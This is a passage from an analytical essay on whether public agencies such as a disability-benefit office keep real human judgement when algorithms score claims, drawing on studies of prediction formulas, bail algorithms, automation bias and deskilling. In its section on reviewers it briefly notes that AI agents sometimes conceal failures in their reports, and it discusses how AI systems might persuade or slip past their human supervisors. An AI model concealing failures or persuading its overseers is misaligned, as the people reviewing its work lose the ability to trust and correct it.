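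Margaryan mostly asserts that machines lack these capacities, and language-model agents have made that harder to take for granted. An agent can draft a plan, check the result and revise the plan, which at least resembles forethought and self-reactiveness. A defender could reply that the agent still works towards a goal somebody gave it, but Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the user also leaves it room to decide how to pursue that goal. If the agency told an agent to "clear the backlog fairly", the agency would set the purpose but leave open most of what happens to Ruth.

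Her recommendation doesn't depend on the claim about capacities, though. Even if a machine could plan and reflect, it might still be wrong for a public agency to let it decide who gets a disability benefit. The word "proxy" also makes this version more demanding than Narayanan and Kapoor's. If software refuses Ruth's claim and nobody reviews the decision, the software is a proxy for the officer, even if the agency has every audit and circuit breaker on Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

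Margaryan herself warns that people may come to depend on the logic built into their tools. She also cites Thomas Fuchs's point that when individuals lose agency to machines, it really passes to whoever designs and controls the machines. She calls her position the human-at-the-helm thesis, but at Ruth's agency that human is the director, and neither Ruth nor the officer has any say in the organisation's direction.

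### Objections and replies

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI may change the economy slowly but denies that this makes it normal. She argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions rather than the technology they are adopting. In her view, earlier technologies gave people better ways to act on their own thinking, whereas AI imitates the thinking. The 2025 guide contains a partial answer. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, only recommending that we treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. That is a reasonable reply about policy, but it doesn't address her point about thinking, since AI, unlike an electric motor, can be used to judge whether a claimant can work.

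She also attacks Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who use AI. She thinks this is true only by their definition, which counts any improvement in AI as an improvement in people. She gives the example of chess, where Garry Kasparov argued for years after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997 that a person and a computer together would beat a computer alone. By about 2013, the person had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess case but attribute it to speed, which they say matters in few real tasks. She replies that AI also overtook people at predicting the structure of proteins, which was never a matter of speed.

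The dispute affects how far anyone can trust a human supervisor to control an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think control is easier if they are right about persuasion, since a supervisor whom the system can persuade can't reliably control it. oliviahelens considers both predictions nearly refuted. On forecasting, she cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Some of her evidence on persuasion comes from debates, where people lose nothing by changing their minds, so it doesn't fully test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests.

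Another critic accepted their economics but thought the risks of AI called for extraordinary government measures. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), sets out the drawbacks of such measures and recommends making society more resilient instead. They also concede in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

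The most important objection for human judgement is that people can control a tool and still stop using their own judgement. Suppose a chief executive asks a program what to do about prices, hiring and investment, and always follows its advice. The program only answers questions, and she can switch it off whenever she likes, so it is a tool by any ordinary standard. But she has stopped judging these matters herself. The same would be true if she used several narrow programs instead of one clever one, so the objection doesn't depend on superintelligence, or on the program acting as an agent.

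Mounk raised a related worry with Narayanan, that companies built around AI from the start might replace much of the human judgement that present companies insist on. In his keynote, Narayanan called the extreme case, in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people, "already dystopian". He said this would be true even if the AI did exactly what its designers intended, because of the harm to human dignity and democratic government, and he wants policy to prevent it. He also warned his audience that they would gradually give up control if they used agents as black boxes or relied on AI for tasks they hadn't mastered.

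These are good warnings, and he says the future he wants is "not guaranteed". But they make the tool view sound more like advice than a description. They also don't settle what to do about the executive. A law against AI running companies wouldn't apply to her, because she keeps all her formal authority even though she signs whatever the program suggests.

### Which claims depend on adoption

Several of the 2025 essay's claims described how much people were using AI at the time, and anyone relying on them now needs to check them against figures for 2026:

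- Modern methods such as transformers were absent from the predictive systems that made consequential decisions about individuals. An agency that uses a language model to recommend refusals would be a counterexample.
- In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.
- AI mostly helped workers modestly and seldom replaced them, apart from a few occupations such as copywriting and translation. (By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the number of human translators had stayed roughly stable.)
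- Nobody had yet seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation stood in the way.
- Organisations would give a system consequential work only after it had proved reliable at less critical work. Incidents involving agents bear on this as much as adoption figures do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers decades, so one year of rapid adoption can't refute it. But they named the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric to track, because regulators might not keep up if it rose quickly. The number of people with a chatbot account won't show whether AI systems remain under human direction. It would be more useful to measure how often officials use these systems to decide cases, and what they do when they disagree with the output.

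### Directing the software and judging the claim

Even if all those figures supported the tool view and Ruth's agency had every control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, the software could still send every letter while the caseworkers scanned documents and answered the phone. People would direct the system completely, but nobody in the agency would judge a claim.

People can control a system without judging each case it handles. Narayanan and Kapoor never claim otherwise, and they openly give up on having a person check every output. Their essay would answer Leo only if controlling the system implied judging each case.

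A defender of this view could say that the system moves judgement from the caseworkers to the director rather than removing it. This is partly true, because she chose the threshold and can rewrite the rules. But she can't notice from her office when a claimant's situation is one that nobody anticipated.

Narayanan's crane analogy suits some uses of AI better than others. A crane operator watches every load and decides where to put it down. An officer does something similar when she has a language model search a long file, finds the letter about the sister and then makes up her own mind. The director is more like the owner of a port full of automatic cranes, who controls far more than any operator does but doesn't see the loads.

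The keynote also includes a standard that would protect Ruth. In describing the "deliver" layer, Narayanan says engineers need to understand their code deeply enough to be accountable for what they release. If an agency held its officers to that standard for each refusal, the officer would have to understand Ruth's claim before signing the letter, and would need a caseload far below sixty files a day. The tool view does not itself require this of the agency, so its supporters would need to add it as a separate demand.

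People may still need to judge some cases themselves to stay in control. Narayanan opposes automating peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers, because he thinks the field would then give up control over its own direction. The same could be true of benefit claims, since the director has no easy way to find out what her formula gets wrong if nobody ever reads one. Auditing one claim in a hundred could keep her well informed without an officer reading every file, but Ruth would then have a one in a hundred chance that somebody reads hers.

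## The view that less human judgement often means better decisions

If an auditor reads one claim in a hundred, Ruth's will probably go unread. Whether that is bad for her depends on how well officers judge the claims they read, and supporters of the procedure view think officers judge worse than most people suppose. The psychologist Paul Meehl started this argument with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas on questions such as who would do well in training and which prisoners would reoffend on parole.

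### Formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compare two ways of combining data to make predictions. In the clinical method, someone thinks over the facts informally and perhaps discusses them with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Across 136 studies, they found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one.

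Grove, Zald and colleagues measured the advantage in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of research on health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than experts' on average, and substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The advantage is modest, but a formula costs almost nothing to run, so an expert who only matches it is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy.

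A formula's inputs can include an interviewer's ratings. An officer at Ruth's agency could ring her, hear about the sister and rate from 0 to 10 how much help she gets, and the formula could add points for that rating. Meehl's followers would not object, because they think people are quite good at gathering information but go wrong when they try to combine it all in their heads.

### Why consistency helps

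A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, while an officer may count hours of work heavily on Monday and hardly at all on Thursday. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. It includes differences between people judging the same case and changes in one person's judgement from day to day. Mullainathan, an economist who also worked on the best-known study of bail decisions, finds both kinds in American criminal justice, where different judges treat similar defendants very differently.

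Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein separate noise from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. If one measures error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, then:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right score for a claim is 50, and three officers give it 40, 50 and 60. Their average score is right, so their bias is zero, but their average squared error is (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67. A formula that always gives the claim 45 has a bias of 5 and no noise, so its average squared error is 25. By this measure the formula is more accurate than the officers, even though it never gives the right score.

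A model trained to imitate an expert can outperform her because it consistently applies the weights she usually gives to each factor, though it also learns her prejudices.

In the same example, the agency pays claims that score 50 or more, so two of the three officers would correctly pay this claim, while the formula would refuse it every time. A formula with a smaller average error can produce more wrong refusals if its errors all fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Adding five points to its scores would fix the problem, but somebody would have to notice it first.

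Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. Ruth's sister seems to be a similar exception, because she changes what the six hours mean. But officers can't be trusted to see exceptions only where they exist. If experts were good at spotting them, they would have beaten the formulas more often than they did. So an agency that lets officers overrule the score for any reason may help Ruth and still make more mistakes overall.

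### The New York bail study

The most influential modern test of this view concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home, which is supposed to depend on what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning algorithm on records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It mainly predicted whether a defendant would fail to return to court, because New York law required judges to consider that risk. The paper counts this failure as crime in its headline figures.

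The researchers could see outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released. They could not know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, and they could not safely assume that he would have behaved like a released defendant with the same record. The judge may have jailed him for something the record leaves out, such as how he acted in the courtroom.

The researchers got round this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants (these numbers are invented). The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to return. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 fail to return. The researchers then use the algorithm to pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900. If 50 of those 100 had failed to return, jailing all 100 would have left 800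 released and 130 failures. That is as many people jailed as under the strict judge, with 20 fewer failures, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what any jailed person would have done if released.

This comparison can show whom else a lenient judge should have jailed, but not which jailed defendants a strict judge should have released. Some simulations also released people whom judges had jailed. For these, the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done, based on the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. In one such simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

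It is hard to explain the judges' results by other goals they may have had, such as preventing violence or reducing racial inequality. Such goals would make it unfair to assess judges only on how well they predicted court appearances, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

The figures describe what would have happened if courts had followed the algorithm. When states gave judges risk scores, the judges were free to ignore them. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, which made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. She found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they returned to their old habits over the following years. Missed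 court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Kentucky used a simpler score than the New York algorithm, so its results don't refute the simulation, but they do show that an agency can't count on simulated gains just by adopting a score.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

If a formula makes fewer mistakes than a person, one may ask why anyone should be entitled to a human decision. European law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq looked for a justification for such a right and concluded that no general one exists.

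Huq begins by asking what the right could mean. People choose the design of every system and the data that go into it, so every machine decision involves people to some degree. A meaningful right must therefore require a person to consider the case after the software has classified someone. Huq focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail. He leaves out most of what happens in trials.

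Accuracy is a weak argument for a right to a human decision. Huq cites research on domestic-violence cases in which following an algorithm could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. He also describes Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes because residents objected. The people who then chose where to look had a far lower success rate.

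Huq thinks dignity may even be a reason to prefer the machine. A claimant who goes before an official has to let a powerful stranger examine her failings, and the official may dislike her. Ruth might rather fill in a form than discuss her back with someone who plainly thinks she is lazy. Leo XIV fears that software will eliminate mercy. Huq replies that, by definition, nobody is entitled to mercy, so it can't be the basis of a right. Leo could accept that and still think a government that leaves room for mercy is better than one that doesn't.

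Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the data scientist Cathy O'Neil described. Taylor was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq replies that any system makes some errors, as criminal courts do, and that the important question is whether the system is flawed. He would spend scarce money on testing and improving the system rather than on reviewing individual cases, because reviewers may introduce more mistakes than they remove. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

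This is persuasive about how an agency should spend most of its money, but less so about Taylor. Criminal courts don't demand certainty, so they tolerate some wrongful convictions, but they don't dismiss a convicted man's new evidence on the grounds that the overall error rate is acceptable. Taylor had information that would have settled her case, and an agency could let people like her correct the record without letting officials reconsider every claim. Huq himself grants that individual reviews might help reveal systemic problems.

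Huq's conclusion has found some support. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* commends a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests that the public may one day ask for decisions by AI. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the European right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity but, unlike Huq, wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency.

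Bhorat (2023), in *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI*, takes the opposite side, arguing for a general right to freedom from automated systems that would protect, among other things, people's ability to make their own decisions. He worries that skills decay when machines take over, as has happened to airline pilots who rely on automated equipment. Comparisons of experts with formulas don't capture this decay because they measure how well each performs at one time. An agency that stops asking officers to judge claims may find after ten years that none of them can tell when the formula is wrong.

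### Objections to deciding by prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the tool view, are also among the sharpest critics of systems like the bail algorithm. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues identified 47 systems that appeared to use machine learning to predict what people will do and make decisions about them on that basis, and argued against their use. They drew the list from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight of the most consequential systems in detail, including tools for screening job applicants, lending money and choosing which families child-protection workers should investigate.

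Ruth's formula doesn't meet their definition because it automates either an existing rule, if officials wrote it by hand, or officers' judgement, if analysts fitted it to those officers' past decisions. It would meet the definition if the agency predicted which claimants would be back at work within two years and refused them now.

Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and they accept that simple formulas someone could work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. But they claim that predictive systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise, so developers should have to justify each system before using it. They make seven objections to these systems.

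Critics point out that an accurate prediction doesn't always lead to a good decision. A school may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because her family is moving to another city, extra teaching won't keep her there. Supporters of prediction reply that some decisions don't require any knowledge of causes. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Bail decisions are fairly similar, because jailing a defendant stops him missing his court date whatever the reason he might have missed it. But Wang and colleagues argue that an algorithm built to choose between jail and release draws attention away from other ways of getting people to court. If a reminder would be enough to get a high-risk defendant to court, the court should send him one.

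A second problem is that developers can rarely measure the outcome they want to predict. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data only record arrests, which are a misleading measure of crime because police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. The best reply is that officials also rely on indirect measures, but don't write them down. Critics can see that a score predicts arrests and demand that it predict something else. A judge's predictions are harder to challenge in this way because she may not know what she is predicting.

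Systems also go wrong when developers train them in one place and courts use them in another. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. But some places that adopted it had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in the training data, so its thresholds led them to jail too many people. A court in a large city could fix this by testing the score on local cases and moving the threshold, but a rural county might wait years for enough cases.

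The fourth objection is that nobody can predict people's lives very well. COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk of reoffending, had access to 137 features, yet it was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A formula with two features did almost as well. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a study lasting several decades to find out why such predictions fail. The families' stories suggested sources of unpredictability that may apply widely. But a poor prediction can still be better than an official's. Meehl would not have been surprised that two features did nearly as well as 137, and this result is a stronger argument against buying an elaborate system than against using a formula.

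Wang and colleagues also object that errors can fall unequally on different groups, in ways that no technical adjustment can fully remove. Huq replies that going back to human decisions leaves the same problem in place and adds more errors. This reply works only where people are less accurate than the system, so an agency would have to check whether they are.

Another objection is that giving everyone a proper chance to contest a decision costs money, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. A supporter could answer that most people won't appeal and that explaining a simple formula costs little, though a low number of appeals may only mean that people have given up. A further objection is that people change their behaviour to suit the score. If claimants learn that Ruth would have got her benefit by working three hours a week, some will cut their hours, and the agency will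 have discouraged the work it wanted to encourage. Written rules have always had this problem, and claimants can rehearse a story for an officer too. Keeping the formula secret would reduce the gaming, but then Ruth couldn't contest it.

The objection about decisions is the strongest, because more accurate predictions would not answer it. Most of the other objections are reasons to test a system before using it. An agency that took them seriously could end up with a short published formula, which is roughly what Meehl's followers recommend.

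### Predicting what will happen and deciding what is owed

A prediction has no effect until somebody attaches a rule to it, as Ruth's agency did when it chose to pay at 50. The same is true of a bank's estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, the example in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish predicting an outcome from choosing how to intervene.

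Some decisions have no outcome to predict. In the studies that compared experts with formulas, researchers could check both against what later happened, such as whether a patient recovered. Nothing that happens to Ruth later will show whether she was entitled to a disability benefit in May. If she is working full time by Christmas, her back may have improved, or she may have run out of money and gone back to cleaning in pain. Analysts could measure how often the formula agrees with tribunals, but they would then be treating the tribunals' judgement as correct, so they couldn't show that the formula is better.

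The evidence about noise still applies to such decisions. If two officers read the same file and reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them has probably misapplied the law, and an agency can discover this without knowing which one. That would be a good reason to give officers clearer rules. But a formula that refused everyone would also remove the disagreement, so consistency alone can't show that a decision is right.

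In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, a made-up war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on 31 American federal judges. The case came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or not, and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. The judges' decisions varied with how sympathetic the defendant was, but precedent had little effect. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran then tried to instruct it to decide more like the judges, without success.

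Thirty-one judges across four versions is fewer than eight for each, and much newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so this one case can't support firm conclusions about judges or language models. It does show how hard it would be to say whether the judges or the model did better. A supporter of the procedure view will say the model did, since precedent is supposed to affect an appeal and a defendant's likeability isn't. Leo might see the judges' response to sympathy as some of the mercy he fears losing. But the judges were responding to details the researchers had added to make the defendant likeable, and the same habit would put a real defendant with a less appealing story at a disadvantage.

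## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation still judge?

An agency that wants a formula's consistency, but also wants someone to notice unusual cases, may let software recommend and a person decide. Ruth's agency does this. Its officer judges a claim if she weighs what is in the file and would have decided differently if the file had given her a reason to. She does not judge it if she would have approved any recommendation the software made.

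A careful officer and one who approves without thinking will both sign a good recommendation, so the signature doesn't show whether the officer used judgement. To tell the difference, researchers have to look at what reviewers do when the recommendation is wrong.

### When a review adds mistakes

Suppose the agency's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. (These numbers are invented.) A reviewer catches 30 of the 100, but she also overturns 45 of the 900 that were right. The agency ends up with:

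100 − 30 + 45 = 115 mistakes

The agency would have made fewer mistakes if the reviewer had signed every recommendation unread. If she keeps overturning 45 correct recommendations, she has to catch more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones to prevent more mistakes than she causes. She could also become more reluctant to intervene. If she still caught 30 wrong recommendations but overturned only 20 correct ones, the agency would make 90 mistakes, compared with 100 if she signed everything unread.

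The catch rate she needs depends on how good the software is. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and f is the share of correct ones that she overturns, her review reduces mistakes only if:

catch rate > f × (1 − w) / w

Here f is 5% and w is 10%, which gives 45%. Now suppose the agency buys better software that gets only 20 in 1,000 recommendations wrong. A reviewer who still overturns 5% of the 980 correct recommendations will introduce 49 errors, so the agency would be worse off even if she caught all 20 mistakes. As software improves, a reviewer has to become much more reluctant to overrule it for her review to remain worthwhile.

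This calculation counts every mistake as equally bad. If the 30 she caught were all wrongful refusals, and the 45 she added were all payments to people who didn't qualify, an agency should still keep her if it thinks a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment.

The calculation also doesn't show whether anyone judged. The reviewer who left 115 mistakes may have thought hard about every file, while an officer who approves every recommendation without judging it leaves 100. Huq, who wants a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, would presumably let the software decide. Weizenbaum would keep the thoughtful reviewer and have to accept the 15 extra mistakes.

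### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects several reasons why reviewers let mistakes through. The paper is about people who supervise agents, but most of the reasons also apply to Ruth's officer.

Anchoring affects the officer as soon as the screen loads, because people are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. If she had read the file first, she might have asked whether Ruth could support herself. After seeing the score of 41, she is more likely to ask whether anything in the file justifies departing from it, and the sister may seem too small a detail to make up nine points.

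Automation bias is worse, because reading the file doesn't always prevent it. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid often missed events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed most of them. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when reliable instruments showed otherwise. Ruth's officer could make either mistake. She might not notice that a payroll record belongs to another woman with Ruth's name, because the software gave no warning, or she might read about the sister and refuse the claim anyway.

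People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. It describes an experiment in which 223 health professionals made simulated diagnoses. Correct advice made them far more likely to be right, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice. The officer can accept the 41 with one click, but she has to reach Ruth by phone to check what her six hours consist of.

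Approval fatigue comes from repetition. Agents often ask permission before taking the next step, and people who have granted dozens of sensible requests stop reading them closely. This can happen even to someone who doesn't trust the software. An officer might start the morning determined to question every score and be signing without reading by the fortieth file. Because the files look alike, she would have no sign that Ruth's needs more care.

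An officer can also lose track of the case. If she requested the clinic records, wrote to the employer and spoke to Ruth herself, she would know the claim well by the time she had to decide it. If an agent did this work, she would get a summary and have to work out what happened from the result. Programmers who supervise coding agents already have this difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues cite research describing them as "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Some assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes the tests. Reading an agent's report isn't a safe substitute for following its work, because agents sometimes conceal failures.

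The slowest of these changes is the loss of skill, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what it is doing, so she is poorly prepared to step in when she is needed most. This could happen at an agency where software decides the ordinary claims and officers see only the unusual ones. The officers would need to be better at judging claims than before, but they would no longer see the ordinary claims from which they had learned to recognise unusual ones.

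A new officer can anchor to the machine's recommendation on her first morning, whereas losing a skill takes months or years. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about anchoring and automation bias from half-hour experiments, but almost nothing about the loss of skill.

### People with scores and people with chatbots

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen tested the kind of review that American judges carry out. They asked people recruited online to predict what criminal defendants would do if released, and showed some participants a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at telling when it was wrong. They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. The participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect whether any defendant was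 released.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI and the two together in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combinations tended to do well where people were better than the AI, perhaps because someone who is good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice. An agency usually buys a scoring system because it believes the system does better than its officers, and adding a person helped least where the AI was already better.

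More recent experiments use chatbots. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

In their first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT whenever they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, each with a confident explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed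 it 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than people working alone, although it was wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when someone adopts an AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as long division, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Ruth's officer offloads if she has software add up the clinic visits, and surrenders if she lets it settle whether Ruth can work.

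But the figure of 79.8% overstates the harm of surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make anyway, and more than half the answers from people working alone were wrong. Someone who accepted the chatbot's answer of "ten cents" might have given that answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Following bad advice also doesn't prove that someone stopped thinking, since she could have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

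In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. This made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but it did not clearly make them worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. When all three experiments were pooled, however, time pressure made surrender more likely relative to correctly overruling the chatbot. So it remains uncertain from these experiments how much of the problem an agency could solve just by giving officers more time.

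In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a chance of winning $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who had neither the money nor the feedback. They also accepted more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

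Suppose officers at Ruth's agency reviewed 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and overruled their software at the same rates. Without rewards or feedback, they would catch 20 mistakes and wrongly overrule about 112 correct recommendations, leaving about 192 mistakes. With rewards and feedback, they would catch 42 and wrongly overrule about 70, leaving about 128. The improvement is large, but the agency would still make fewer mistakes, 100, with no review.

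Officers might not behave like this. They know more about benefit claims than the average person knows about puzzles, and they might rarely overrule software that is right nine times out of ten. All three experiments took place in a laboratory or online, and participants got feedback within seconds. Ruth's officer might wait a year to learn that a tribunal had reversed her decision, or never learn.

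### Doctors with good and bad advice

Medicine provides evidence from real work as well as experiments, and some of it favours keeping a person and a machine together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI to make diagnoses. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readings. They also had 44% less reading to do. In a colonoscopy trial, software that marks possible growths in the bowel raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

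These doctors could quickly check the software's suggestions by looking at the spots it marked on the screen. A score of 41 doesn't point to anything in Ruth's file that an officer could look at. Software that highlighted the sentence about the sister in the doctor's letter would be much closer to what helped in the colonoscopy trial, and would leave the officer to decide what the sentence meant for the claim.

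Doctors gained less from AI when they had to reason their way to a diagnosis. In the only randomised trial of this that Sánchez found, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. Automation bias can't explain that result, since doctors who accepted all its answers would have scored higher. Reviewers can also trust software too little. In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, the review was harmful because the reviewer wrongly reversed 45 of them.

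*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial to measure how far doctors accept bad advice from ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the researchers recruited doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and let them choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 doctors diagnosed six cases, and all of them had 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. Half of the doctors received correct suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

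The errors misled doctors despite their training, as Sánchez reports. This suggests that an agency may not be able to prevent automation bias just by training its officers. But both groups had ChatGPT, so although the trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better with none. They were also diagnosing written cases, with no patient to examine or question.

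Experience seems to affect how much a suggestion changes someone's mind. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood disorders but made no difference to specialists. When the model's answers were biased, the less experienced doctors lost much of the benefit. The people who gain most from advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is bad. An agency that replaces its senior officers with cheaper recruits, expecting software to guide them, would be relying on those recruits to catch the software's mistakes.

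### Do reviewers lose their skill?

The most widely discussed evidence for skill loss comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. If lost skill caused the drop, it is the effect Bainbridge described. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed, such as which patients came in. Sánchez treats the result as a signal for others to test, not as an established effect.

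*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study that looked for the same effect and did not find it. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and then to 36.3% afterwards, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting change in either direction.

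This weakens the Polish finding but doesn't refute it. Only thirteen doctors took part, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. By a rough conversion, the margin of error for experienced doctors runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland is still possible. Skill might also have dipped when the software was removed and then recovered with practice, and an average over the whole last phase could hide that dip.

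Students may be at greater risk than doctors, because they have not yet acquired the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced how much people retained from working on maths problems, while calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not. The paper explains the difference in Shaw and Nave's terms: a calculator leaves the reasoning to the student, while a chatbot can do the reasoning too. The effect also depended on age and supervision. A recruit who joins Ruth's agency after the software arrives is in a similar position, because she may never decide a claim by herself and so may never learn how.

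An officer who reviews software's recommendations needs to be able to decide claims herself, but the software gives her less practice at it. If she can no longer decide a claim without a recommendation, she can't tell whether the recommendation is wrong. This makes her loss of skill more serious than that of sailors who can't navigate by the stars, since with GPS they seldom need to.

### Messages that people send unchanged

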